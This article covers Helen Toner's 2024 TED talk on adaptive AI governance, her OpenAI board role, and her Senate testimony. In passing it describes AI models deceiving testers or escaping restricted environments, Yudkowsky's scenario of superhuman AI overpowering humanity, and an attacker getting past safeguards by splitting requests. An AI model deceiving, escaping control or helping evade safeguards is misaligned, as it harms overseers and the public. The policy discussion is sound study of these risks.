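# Helen Toner's TED talk on governing AI that is hard to predict

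## Helen Toner and AI policy before April 2024

"How to govern AI, even if it's hard to predict" is an 11-minute talk that Helen Toner, an Australian researcher on AI policy, gave at the TED2024 conference in Vancouver on 16 April 2024. Toner argued that experts don't fully understand artificial intelligence and disagree about where it is going, so governments should choose policies that help them see what is happening and adjust. This approach is called adaptive governance: lawmakers gather information about a technology and change the rules as they learn more, rather than basing them on a single forecast.

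Toner is better known for helping to fire Sam Altman as chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, than for her TED talk. She was one of four directors who voted to remove him five months before the talk. He was back within five days, and she lost her board seat. The talk's argument predates the vote, and most of it comes from her job at a Washington think tank.

### Toner's career

Toner was born in Melbourne in 1992 and earned a degree in chemical engineering there. As a student she came across the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. She later worked for two organisations close to it, the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 2018 she spent nine months in Beijing, studying Chinese and researching AI and defence. The following year she moved to Washington to help found the Center for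 Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Toner (2024) wrote in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, a statement to a US Senate subcommittee that September, that she had worked on AI policy for eight years, focusing on national security, competition between the US and China, and AI safety.

CSET is part of a university, but its staff write for policymakers and seldom for academic journals. It employs data scientists and its own Chinese-language translators. In a typical early project, in 2019, its researchers examined the inputs to AI progress (talent, data and chips) and asked where export controls on China would be effective. Toner explained in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast on careers and global problems, that a control is pointless if the buyer can get the product elsewhere, as with light bulbs. It can work on the machines that print the most advanced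 chips, because a single Dutch company makes them. The US government later restricted those machines.

Open Philanthropy funded CSET's launch with a grant of $55 million over five years. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky held a seat on OpenAI's board, and in 2021 he invited Toner to replace him in the part-time, unpaid position.

### The OpenAI board

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control after the organisation added a for-profit arm in 2019. In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published "Decoding Intentions", a CSET paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. They credited Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, with holding back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something comparable, in contrast to the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to set off. In an email quoted by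 Futurism from The New York Times, Altman complained that the paper put OpenAI at risk during a federal investigation and that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." Toner alleged on a podcast in May 2024, Quartz reported, that he had lied to other directors to get her removed over the paper. On 17 November 2023 Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever dismissed Altman. They said in a public statement that day (OpenAI, 2023) that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Within three days 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to quit, and Microsoft, a major partner and investor in OpenAI, had offered Altman a job. OpenAI then took him back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the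 board.

The two sides agree more than one might expect about the reasons for Altman's dismissal. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI released only a summary, in March 2024, which said the firm had found a breakdown of trust and no underlying concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm judged that the old board's public statement was accurate and that the board had the power to dismiss Altman. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal."

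Toner's own account is also about trust. Testifying by video in May 2026, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk had brought against OpenAI, she described "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, CBS News reported. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts an example involving safety. Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. A director could therefore lose confidence in Altman over a safety review without thinking the product unsafe, so WilmerHale's finding and Toner's complaint can both be right. Under cross-examination at the same trial, Altman denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

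Toner told the senators she had concluded from these events that a company's internal guardrails are fragile when money is at stake. This is her interpretation of one very unusual week, and she was involved in it. Still, the directors had all the legal power they needed and could not make their decision last.

### Neural networks and the vocabulary of AI policy

Some technical background helps in understanding the claim that experts do not understand AI, which seems odd at first because people built these systems.

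A neural network is a computer program that consists mostly of numbers. Each small unit in it takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a "weight", adds up the results and, after a simple adjustment, passes the total on to further units. Engineers choose the layout, but the weights come from training. Engineers start with random weights, give the network an example (say, a sentence whose next word is hidden), measure how far off its guess was, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training on trillions of words, the network can write essays and working code. Nobody wrote its billions of weights by hand, so when the system invents a citation, engineers can't look up a line that explains why. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the numbers are doing, for instance by looking for patterns of activity that appear whenever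 the text is about a particular subject.

Researchers have to test a network to find out what it can do, because nobody can tell from its weights. This testing, called measurement or evaluation, covers a system's abilities and its risks. A tester might set the system a thousand exam questions, or check whether it can help a novice with dangerous laboratory work. If the system fails a test, that proves little, since a better-worded request or an extra tool might have brought the ability out. Toner called the science "extremely immature" in her Senate statement. In 2024 there was no agreed method for comparing the capabilities of different models, assessing their risks, or telling how fast the field was moving towards artificial general intelligence.

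The meaning of that last term, AGI for short, is disputed. Toner glossed it as AI that is roughly as smart as a human. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), from a former member of OpenAI's technical staff at the same hearing, cites the company's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A system that could do most paid office work but lacked abilities that any child has might meet OpenAI's definition but not Toner's. Toner advised lawmakers not to wait for the perfect definition, since companies were already spending billions of dollars on machines that do more and more of what only people used to do.

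In an audit, an outside body with access to a company's systems checks those systems and the company's safety claims. A company that will not publish its methods can show them to a vetted auditor who must keep them confidential, which Toner described as a middle ground between total secrecy and total transparency. In 2024, AI auditors had very few standards comparable to the accounting standards that financial auditors check against.

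### The rules in spring 2024

When Toner gave her talk, there were some rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, but they were new and largely unfinished. The best short survey is her own *Governance for Advanced General-Purpose AI* (Toner, 2024), from three months later. In it, she told an audience of mostly technical researchers that governments were in a "watch and wait" mode and had enacted fairly light, precautionary measures.

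In the United States the main instrument was an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Toner described the order, which was not a law, as the White House stretching its existing powers as far as it could without Congress. Developers had to notify the government when they trained any model that took more than 10^26 operations (elementary steps of arithmetic, such as a single multiplication), and to share the results of their safety tests. A commentary in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, pointed out that no model to date had used that much computing power, so the requirement concerned the next generation of models.

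The European Union set its threshold ten times lower in the EU AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved in March 2024 but which still needed a final vote by member governments. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the EU, evaluate and manage the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. As a rule of thumb, training takes roughly six operations per weight for each word or word-fragment of text, so a model with a trillion weights trained on ten trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10^25 operations, which would have put it under the European rules but not the American ones.

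China had regulations on "deep synthesis" (mainly deepfakes) and on generative AI, which also required developers to register and share information with the state.

Meanwhile, AI companies were writing rules for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, a month after the talk. All three documents rely on if-then commitments. If tests find that a model has reached a given level of danger in an area such as cyberattacks, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further. The companies set the levels, ran the tests and could rewrite the documents. Several companies had also promised the White House in the summer of 2023 that they would test their models, share information about risks and give third parties some access.

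The most recent step was an agreement that the US and British governments signed on 1 April 2024. Each had recently set up an AI safety institute to test advanced models. Under the agreement, the two institutes would develop tests together, exchange staff and carry out at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model. Neither institute could force a company to hand over a model.

These were the only rules in April 2024, and for almost all of them, officials or companies had yet to settle exactly what a developer must test and report. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the EU's duties for large models began to apply that August. Several US states have since passed laws of their own, and both safety institutes have changed their names.

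### Where the argument came from

Toner had already put most of the talk's proposals in writing. On 26 October 2023, four days before Biden's order and three weeks before the vote on Altman, CSET published *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a post in which Toner and Timothy Fist drew lessons from a series of workshops. Fist was a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. The workshop participants included both supporters and sceptics of regulation, and staff from Microsoft and OpenAI served as technical contributors.

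Much of the post is about how hard it is to say which systems a law should cover. "Frontier" can mean whatever is currently at the cutting edge, or it can mean any model above a fixed level of danger, which will cover more and more old and ordinary models as the technology improves. Toner and Fist preferred the moving definition because governments know least about the cutting edge. They saw merit in computation thresholds like 10^26, because among models of the same type the amount of computation tracks capability closely and is fairly easy to measure, and a high threshold spares small developers. But new methods may need less computation, and companies have a reason to account for their computation in ways that keep them under the threshold. They compared this to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large sums into smaller ones.

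Toner and Fist mainly recommended that the government start by improving its view of the field, perhaps through a registry in which developers would record the computation a model used, its test results and how the company handled risk. They took the registry idea from a Carnegie Endowment commentary. Reporting faced fewer obstacles in 2023 than licences to train a model, compulsory safety measures or a prescribed set of danger tests. For those, there was no settled good practice to write into law, the agencies lacked expertise, and heavy burdens would invite evasion. The office that ran the registry could be a "seed crystal" for wider expertise. Developers would at first report only which tests they ran, and regulators would later turn the useful ones into requirements. Toner and Fist listed outside audits, whistleblower protection and a system for sharing incidents as areas for further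 work.

The weak point of a registry is that it would make a government better informed without ensuring that the government acts. Toner and Fist claimed only that the information would put a government in a position to respond.

"Decoding Intentions", from the same month, gives a reason for outsiders to check what companies report. It discusses what political scientists call costly signals, which the CSET summary defines as statements or actions whose sender loses money, reputation or political standing by failing to follow through. A public pledge to test models commits the company a little, because breaking it is embarrassing. Money already spent on testing facilities is harder to fake, and a commitment to continuing verification brings new costs every year. By this logic, a government should give almost no weight to a press release about responsible AI, because issuing one costs so little.

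In the talk, Toner drew on this earlier work in recommending disclosure by companies, outside audits, the collection of incidents and investment in the science of measurement. She left out the registry, the thresholds and the problem of definition, which would have been hard to cover in eleven minutes. In October 2023 she had thought that disclosure was ready for legislation but that audits and incident-sharing needed more investigation. In the talk, six months later, she recommended all three without making that distinction.

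## What the talk argued

Toner (2024) opened *How to Govern AI* by saying that non-experts often told her they didn't understand AI, and experts often told her that nobody did. She added that experts know plenty about building and running AI systems but much less about what happens inside them, so they struggle to say what AI will be able to do next, or even what it can do now. But she argued that AI is already everywhere, and governments can't wait for things to become clearer.

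### Why AI is hard to predict

Researchers don't agree on what intelligence is. Toner contrasted them with the Wright brothers, who at first didn't know how to build a plane, though everyone knew what it meant to fly. In AI, some experts think intelligence is mainly about solving problems, others think it is about learning and adapting, and it is unclear whether emotions or a body play a part. These intuitions lead to very different forecasts. If a chatbot passes a law exam, somebody who equates intelligence with problem-solving may conclude that human-level AI is close, while somebody who thinks a mind needs a body may conclude that the work has barely begun. Another exam result won't settle their disagreement, because they disagree about what exams show.

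This disagreement hinders forecasting more than it hinders regulation. An official who wants to know whether a model can help a criminal write malware can test for that without a theory of intelligence.

Toner also argued that the field's vocabulary was unhelpful. For a long time, many people had sorted AI into two categories: narrow AI, which did one task such as recommending the next YouTube video, and AGI, which could do everything a human could. ChatGPT fit neither category. It could code, write poetry and help fix a car, but when Toner spoke it was still a long way from doing everything as well as a person. She concluded that generality was the wrong way to distinguish intelligent machines from other machines, and that the field didn't agree on what it was trying to build.

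European lawmakers had already run into this problem. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems mainly by their use, such as hiring or credit scoring. A chatbot has no single use, so lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models partway through the negotiations.

The remaining difficulty Toner described was understanding the inside of neural networks. Researchers can look inside a network, though they often call it a black box. They find the weights, as many as trillions of numbers, and have no good way yet of working out what they all do. Toner said this was because there are just too many of them, though she allowed that there was "a little bit more to it than that, but not a lot."

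The quantity of numbers in a neural network is only part of what makes it hard to understand. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and an idea often involves many units at once. A phone book also contains many numbers, but it is easy to use because each number belongs to one person. Faster computers would help a lot if quantity were the only problem, but researchers also have to work out which pieces are worth labelling.

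Toner said that people who build a new technology normally understand it thoroughly, but there are exceptions. Engineers had been pumping out mines with steam engines for a century before Sadi Carnot worked out what limits an engine's efficiency, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone could explain how it relieves pain. These cases still support her conclusion, since doctors could learn a good deal about aspirin's safety by watching its effects on patients. AI is harder to test than a drug. A drug trial checks one substance against one illness at a known dose, while a language model has an open-ended list of uses and testers have to guess which abilities to look for.

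### Advice for the public

Toner advised everyone not to be intimidated by the technology or by the people building it. She thought AI was confusing but not magical, and said the parts nobody understands would not stay opaque forever. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told the same conference that AI was "a new kind of digital species", according to Axios' *AI optimists crowd out doubters at TED* (2024).

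As evidence, she cited interpretability research. She said one team had identified parts of a neural network that they could dial up or down to make the AI's answers happier or angrier, more honest or more Machiavellian. She didn't name the team, but her description closely fits "Representation Engineering", an October 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues that deals with emotions, honesty and power-seeking in language models.

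The researchers gave a model many pairs of prompts that differed in one respect. For example, one prompt might tell the model to answer honestly and the other to answer dishonestly. For each prompt, they recorded how active the units in the network were, which gave them a long list of numbers. Then they looked for the direction in which the honest lists tended to differ from the dishonest ones. If a network had only two units, and their activity averaged (3, 1) on honest prompts and (1, 2) on dishonest ones, the "honesty direction" would be the difference, (2, −1). A real model has thousands of units in every layer, but the method is the same.

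Researchers can measure how far the network's activity points along such a direction while the model answers a question, which gives them a rough lie detector. They can also add the direction to the activity while the model is writing, which makes its answers more honest, or subtract it, which makes them less honest. So the "parts" that the team dialled up and down were patterns across many units, not separate components.

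This is good evidence that researchers can learn something about what the numbers do, but weaker evidence that they will soon understand the whole system, since people can turn up a thermostat without knowing how the boiler works. The method also finds only the concepts that researchers have thought to write prompts about, whereas governments would most like to know about abilities that nobody suspected. Toner said only that if this kind of research advanced, people "might have a much clearer understanding" in five or ten years.

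Toner complained that technologists sometimes act as though only people "elbows deep in the technical details" are entitled to an opinion. Her employer, CSET, said the talk's message was that everyone has a role in determining AI's future.

She gave a better example of this a month later, in an interview for The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). Police had relied only on a faulty facial recognition match to jail a woman who was eight months pregnant. The interviewer brought up Madison Square Garden, the New York arena, which had used facial recognition to keep out lawyers involved in lawsuits against its owner, and Toner thought the limits on private uses should probably be tighter. People can ask whether the police should need more evidence than a match, or how a person can contest one, without knowing how a neural network works. The principle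 is harder to apply to technical questions, such as whether a laboratory's tests would catch a model that could help make a biological weapon, because most citizens will have to rely on somebody else to answer them.

### Four policies for governments

Toner's advice to policymakers was to aim for adaptability, and she named four policies that would help: better measurement, disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. (She gave the Senate a longer list that September.)

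Toner argued that companies should have to tell the public what AI they are building, "what their systems can do, and how they're managing risks", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Former OpenAI Board Member Calls for Audits of Top AI Companies* (2024). She also wanted companies to let in "AI auditors" so that they "aren't just grading their own homework", according to a copy of Bloomberg's report posted on OODA Loop, a security news site. Axios noted that she particularly meant the companies at the leading edge. She proposed collecting data on what happened when things go wrong, as investigators do after plane crashes. Bloomberg gave the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack.

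The four policies depend on one another. For example, a new model might be able to find security holes in hospital software. Testers measure how good it is at this, and the company discloses the result along with its safeguards. An auditor repeats some of the tests and checks that the safeguards exist. An attacker still gets past the safeguards by splitting the job into requests that each look harmless, and a hospital reports the attack. The company learns about a trick that nobody had tested for and adds it to the tests. The company would have little to disclose without measurement, and nobody outside could tell whether to believe its disclosures without audits.

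Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics specialist who also spoke at TED2024, had a different idea about who should check AI systems. Axios reported that she argued for something like a "right to repair", which would let people find and fix flaws in these systems. Many users will find problems that a small team of auditors would miss. But auditors can examine a model before its release, when users don't yet have access to it.

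The comparison with plane crashes only partly fits. A crash is hard to hide, and investigators can usually recover a recording of the flight. The victim of a cyberattack may never find out that the attacker used AI, and the AI company may hold the logs that would show it. Defining incidents broadly therefore helps. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts events that "did or could have caused harm", so a company would report attacks it stopped as well as those that succeeded.

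Aviation also shows what can happen when companies assess the safety of their own products. The American regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. One of the planes crashed in October 2018, and the regulator sent pilots new instructions but let the model keep flying. Aviation has some of the best incident reporting of any industry, but authorities around the world grounded the model only after a second plane crashed the following March, bringing the deaths to 346.

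### How strict to be in the meantime

Toner's argument comes down to something like this:

1. Nobody can reliably predict what AI will be able to do, and nobody fully knows what it can do now.
2. AI is already in wide use, so waiting for certainty has costs of its own.
3. Measurement, disclosure, audits and incident reports will show whether AI is becoming dangerous.
4. Governments that see danger coming will respond in time.
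5. Governments should therefore adopt these policies now, and adjust their other rules as they learn.

The claims about uncertainty and waiting are hard to dispute. The claim that the policies will reveal danger is weaker, because a model may have a dangerous ability that a test fails to detect. The assumption about governments is weaker still, and Toner and Fist had not made it when they proposed their registry.

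Even if all of it is true, a government still has to decide what rules to have while the information comes in, and the argument doesn't settle that. An example with made-up numbers (not Toner's) shows why.

Suppose AI progress has a 0.4 chance of being dangerous and a 0.6 chance of being benign. Strict rules cause society a loss of 20 if progress is benign, because they hold back useful products, and no loss if it is dangerous. Light rules cause no loss if progress is benign and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. The government can also combine light rules with monitoring, which costs 3 and has a probability q of giving a warning in time to avoid the whole loss of 100.

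| Policy | Cost if benign | Cost if dangerous | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Light rules | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Light rules plus monitoring | 3 | 3 + 100(1 − q) | 40(1 − q) + 3 |

A government that will have light rules anyway should almost certainly pay for monitoring. Light rules alone cost 40 on average, and monitoring lowers that as long as q is above 0.075, so even a fairly bad warning system is worth having. But strict rules cost only 12 on average, and light rules plus monitoring cost less than that only if q is above 0.775. If the warning system works half the time, light rules plus monitoring cost 23, nearly twice as much as strict rules.

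The answer also depends on how likely danger is. For an optimist who puts the chance at 0.1 instead of 0.4, the average loss is 18 under strict rules and 10 under light ones. Adding a warning system that works 60% of the time reduces the loss under light rules to 7, so the optimist should choose light rules with monitoring. For someone who stays at 0.4, the same combination has an average loss of 19, and strict rules are the better choice. Two people can therefore agree that monitoring's benefits far outweigh its drawbacks and still disagree about how strict the law should be.

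A government could also combine monitoring with strict rules at the start, then relax them if the evidence is reassuring. In the original example, this beats strict rules alone if monitoring has more than a one-in-four chance of showing in time that progress is benign. That may be hard to achieve, since it's easier to show that a model can do something dangerous than to show that it can't. Strict rules are also politically hard to remove once a government office and a compliance industry have grown up around them. This is probably the best reason for starting with light rules, and it has little to do with how well anyone understands AI.

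Toner thinks the right level of strictness depends on how AI is used. In The TED AI Show interview, she was happy to let Spotify choose her songs because little happens if it gets them wrong. When companies or courts use AI to decide who gets a loan or parole, she thought, the systems have to work well and people need a way to challenge the decision. She expected society to adapt to some harms without new laws. For example, scammers had begun to clone the voices of people's relatives, and she guessed that within five years few people would still fall for it. This is sensible advice about the AI that people meet in daily life, but it helps less with a frontier model whose uses and dangers nobody has discovered yet, where the choice between strict and light rules is hardest.

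### Eliezer Yudkowsky and the second try

Adaptive governance relies on people being able to learn from their mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked since 2001 on how to stop powerful AI from killing everyone, argued at TED2023 that people won't get that chance with smarter-than-human AI.

Yudkowsky started from nearly the same premise as Toner. He told the audience that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do, and that nobody can calculate when they will overtake humanity. He guessed it would take between zero and two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. He expected an AI clever enough to be truly dangerous to differ in important ways from the weaker ones before it, so safety methods that had worked on the weaker systems would fail. Scientists normally learn from a failure like that and try again, but Yudkowsky said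 that in this case everyone would already be dead.

Yudkowsky also answered people who think an unpredictable future calls for an open mind. He can't predict the moves of Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, because if he could, he would play as well as it does. But he can predict who will win. Similarly, he thought people could know how a conflict with a superior AI would end without knowing how it would go. The analogy's weakness is that Stockfish's programmers built it to beat its opponent, so the example assumes that AI will be playing against humanity. Many people who reject his forecast doubt that assumption.

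If Yudkowsky is right, incident reporting is useless for the case that matters most, because no one would survive to file a report. If the harm from unchecked danger in the worked example is raised from 100 to 10,000 and the other numbers stay the same, light rules plus monitoring beat strict rules only if the monitoring gives a timely warning more than 99.7% of the time. No test of AI is close to that reliable. Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on large training runs. Governments would track every sale of the specialised chips, watch every data centre, and be willing to destroy an unmonitored one in a country outside the agreement, even at the risk of war. He said he didn't expect this to happen.

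Toner later developed an idea that sounds like a reply to Yudkowsky. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a podcast interview, discusses what she calls adaptation buffers, the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide availability. Society can use this time to build defences against misuse. If one company's model learns to hack power stations, for example, the owners have until the ability becomes cheap and common to fix their software. The buffer helps with harms that come from many people having a capability, but there is no buffer for the first system that has it, which is what Yudkowsky fears.

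Toner gives a better answer in the talk itself, which is that measurement, disclosure and audits don't have to wait for a disaster. Testers can examine a model during training or before its release. If weaker models begin to deceive their testers or escape restricted environments, governments can then tighten the rules, up to a ban. A ban would need this work anyway. Governments are unlikely to threaten each other's data centres on one researcher's word, but they might reach an agreement based on test results they all trusted.

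Toner's approach works only if warning signs appear in systems that people can still control and the tests detect them. Yudkowsky doubts that weaker systems will reveal enough about stronger ones, and Toner's own low opinion of the tests makes it hard to be confident in them. A government that gives Yudkowsky's scenario even a small chance would therefore want some strict rules for the largest training runs before any warning comes, and it could adopt them and still follow all of Toner's recommendations.

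## How the talk was received in 2024, and Toner's fuller case to the Senate

Few people responded to the talk in print. Those who did mostly gave it a sentence or two of approval, and nobody seems to have published a detailed criticism of it. Six weeks later Toner gave an interview about Altman's dismissal that drew far more attention. She made her fullest case for the talk's proposals in September, when she testified to the Senate.

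### Responses to the talk

Bloomberg Law reported on the talk the same day. The report opened with disclosure and audits, and its headline identified Toner only as a former OpenAI board member. The talk was news partly because she had rarely appeared in public since leaving the board.

Axios complained that the technology leaders at the conference had mentioned AI's risks only briefly. The investor Vinod Khosla promised free medical advice and education for all. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, hoped AI would one day reveal the whole tree of knowledge, beyond the few limbs science sees now. Axios put Toner and Rumman Chowdhury among "a few more sober voices" from outside the companies.

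Hassabis also acknowledged that competition from ChatGPT had pushed Google to release its own generative AI tools earlier than it otherwise would have, which helps Toner's case. He thought this had worked out fine, because tens of millions of people found the tools useful despite their flaws. He may be right, but he was judging his own company's decision.

The warmest response came from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called the talk "arguably the most sober of the day". He thought Silicon Valley's hostility to regulation was a mistake, arguing that cars would never have caught on without traffic laws and streetlights. He expected that without rules on transparency and auditing, the public would turn against AI as it had turned against nuclear power. It also worried him that OpenAI's board had lost someone with Toner's views and that none of the new directors had a similar background.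 Marcus already favored regulating AI and had urged the Senate to do so a year earlier.

Dev Patnaik, a consultant who had attended TED for 18 years, left Toner's talk off his list of ten notable talks in Jump Associates' *Notes From TED … A Recap Of Last Week's Conference In Vancouver*. He put Suleyman's first. But there were 84 speakers, and Suleyman's was the only talk on the list that was mainly about AI, so the omission is weak evidence of what Patnaik thought of Toner's.

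TED released Toner's talk on its TED Talks Daily podcast on 1 May, and CSET's *Helen Toner at TED2024* (2024) announced it the same day. In July, TED ran the talk again on its TED Tech podcast, whose host added comments on keeping AI in line with human interests without stifling innovation. These releases gave the talk a large potential audience, but they do not show what listeners thought of it.

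### The TED AI Show interview

On 28 May TED released a 40-minute interview with Toner on The TED AI Show. She alleged that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. She said the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch on Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, though he presented himself as having no financial interest in the company. She also said two executives had described "psychological abuse" to the board and sent screenshots to support their accounts.

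Fortune called Toner's appearance on The TED AI Show a "bombshell interview" in Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). The article quotes Toner's post saying that most of the episode was about AI policy, but it covers almost none of that part. TED also shared the episode on TED Talks Daily and on the podcast Fixable, where the introduction to The TED AI Show promised "a look behind the curtain" of the company that made ChatGPT. Someone posted *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research.

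OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, sent the programme a statement saying the company was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues." He cited the WilmerHale review and the employees who had asked for Altman's return. He didn't respond to her specific claims about ChatGPT or the fund, or mention her policy proposals. People could support or oppose audits regardless of whether they believed Toner or sided with Altman.

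Toner and her fellow former director Tasha McCauley did connect the two subjects in an article for The Economist that May. As Hetzner reported, they argued that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI, and that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

The interviewer, Bilawal Sidhu, had expected Toner to want as many laws as possible, but she told him that existing law already covers a good deal of AI. Discrimination is illegal whether or not it involves an algorithm, transport officials handle self-driving cars, and banking regulators handle banks. These agencies may only need more staff or slightly different powers. Among newer measures, she liked the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order because it gave the government information without requiring developers to get approval. Sidhu contrasted this with India, which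 had recently told companies to get approval for every AI model they deployed, then reversed itself after a backlash.

Toner also said that a typical Senate staffer writing the rules might cover technology along with trade, veterans' affairs, agriculture and education. Staffers like this need outside help, and AI companies are happy to provide it. Toner thought the companies should take part but shouldn't make up most of the participants, and that independent groups needed enough money to take part too.

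### What holds policy back

In her talk that July to technical researchers at an event run by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, Toner described the obstacles more fully. Some of the obstacles had nothing to do with AI. A friend who knew Congress well had told her that the House of Representatives was in its worst shape since the Civil War, and the long American election campaign had brought most business to a halt. She also thought it was legitimate to worry that hasty rules would hurt innovation or entrench the biggest companies. And governments had few people who understood the technology well enough to write good rules.

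The other obstacles were in the field of AI itself. Experts and governments lacked shared concepts. The EU wrote rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and the White House for "dual-use foundation models". China used two terms, "deep synthesis" and "generative AI", with basically the same definition. When experts use different words, politicians can't easily tell whether they are warning about the same thing.

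There was also little evidence, which Toner thought was partly unavoidable for people trying to prevent disasters that haven't happened yet. She asked the researchers to look for smaller parts of the feared problems that they could already demonstrate, such as deception by an AI model. Finally, policymakers like to act on what experts agree on, and AI experts agreed on very little.

In the TED talk, Toner treated this disagreement as a reason to adopt certain policies, while in her Senate testimony she gave it as a reason that policy had stayed so light. It can be both, because senators don't need to know which forecast is right to make a company report its test results, but they will need much more agreement among experts that a model is dangerous if they want to stop its release. Toner's approach therefore postpones the need for consensus until the decisions get harder. She hoped researchers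 could supply better concepts, evidence and consensus within a few years.

### The Senate testimony

On 17 September 2024, Toner testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, with Josh Hawley as its senior Republican. She presented six "policy building blocks" and gave advice on preparing for stronger oversight.

The first building block in Toner's written statement was disclosure. She proposed that developers of "high-stakes" AI report on their training data, their tests, how they manage risk and what goes wrong in the real world. They would also report on AI they use internally, perhaps before anyone outside the company knows it exists, and share their safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. She suggested that Congress start by writing the reporting rules for advanced AI into law. The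 Commerce Department had published a draft of those rules six days earlier, but they relied on Biden's order, which could be revoked by a later president and was revoked by the next one.

Toner proposed incident reporting as a separate policy in the talk, but in her testimony she included it among the things developers must disclose. This is narrower, because developers can report only the incidents they know about. A hospital that suffers an AI-assisted attack would still have nowhere in particular to report it.

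Toner also asked for more money for research on measurement and safety, through bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. She proposed that the government require audits for some AI systems and set up a federal authority to license the auditors.

An exchange with Hawley, in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) of the hearing, shows why disclosure without audits may not achieve much. Hawley read out Altman's earlier testimony that OpenAI tested its systems extensively before release, brought in outside experts and had strong safety monitoring, and asked whether this was accurate. Toner said it could be an accurate description of the company's activities, but that the real questions were how much was enough and who decided. A company could truthfully say "we test for safety" whether its safety team helped design a product from the start or got it a couple of weeks before launch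 with instructions to do its best.

Toner gave an example from her time on OpenAI's board, when Microsoft gave GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety committee. An auditor could have caught this by comparing release dates with the committee's records.

The whistleblower proposal addressed a gap in American law. Existing protections generally cover people who report lawbreaking, but much of what worries AI employees is legal. According to Hendrix, Toner told the senators that an employee with concerns would have to guess, for instance, whether the problem was financial enough for the securities regulator to protect them. William Saunders, another witness, said OpenAI had made departing employees promise not to criticise the company or lose their shares in it. He wanted protection for people who report serious risks to society even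 if no one has broken the law. A disclosure law would close part of the gap by itself, since lying in a required safety report would then be illegal.

Senator Dick Durbin doubted that the government could regulate an industry whose experts it couldn't match. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher formerly at Google, noted that big technology companies offer pay packages of a million dollars. Toner thought people focused too much on salaries and then gave up. She knew several talented people who wanted to work for the government but couldn't get through its hiring process, and those who got in had to use very old computers. Congress could fix both problems without matching Silicon Valley's pay. The other items on her list depend on this policy capacity, because somebody has to read the reports and notice what is missing.

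Her last building block was to clarify liability, meaning who pays when AI causes harm. Senator John Kennedy asked why ordinary contract and injury law wasn't enough. Toner answered that one company may train a model, another may build a product on it and a third may use that product, and it is unclear which is responsible when something goes wrong. Clear liability would encourage all three to be careful without a regulator having to foresee every accident. It works less well for disasters so large that no company could pay for them.

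Toner also advised Congress to design stronger oversight in advance and bring it in as AI advanced, "perhaps quickly, perhaps slowly". She pointed to the companies' if-then commitments as a model. This partly fixes a weakness of the TED talk, which left governments to work out their response after the warning came. But she didn't propose any danger levels, which would be the hardest part to agree on.

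### Whether it is too early for rules

Every witness listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) supported more regulation. One of the best-known opponents is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies. In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he argued that people who fear an AI catastrophe have no testable hypothesis. He also warned that big companies would use regulation to protect themselves from start-ups.

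Toner responded to a milder argument that she said AI companies often make, that the science of AI safety is too young for any regulation. She told the senators that the companies were in effect admitting that they can't tell when their systems will become smarter than people or make sure that the systems won't cause massive harm, and then asking everyone to trust them while they race their competitors. Meanwhile they keep building, and their products already affect hundreds of millions of people.

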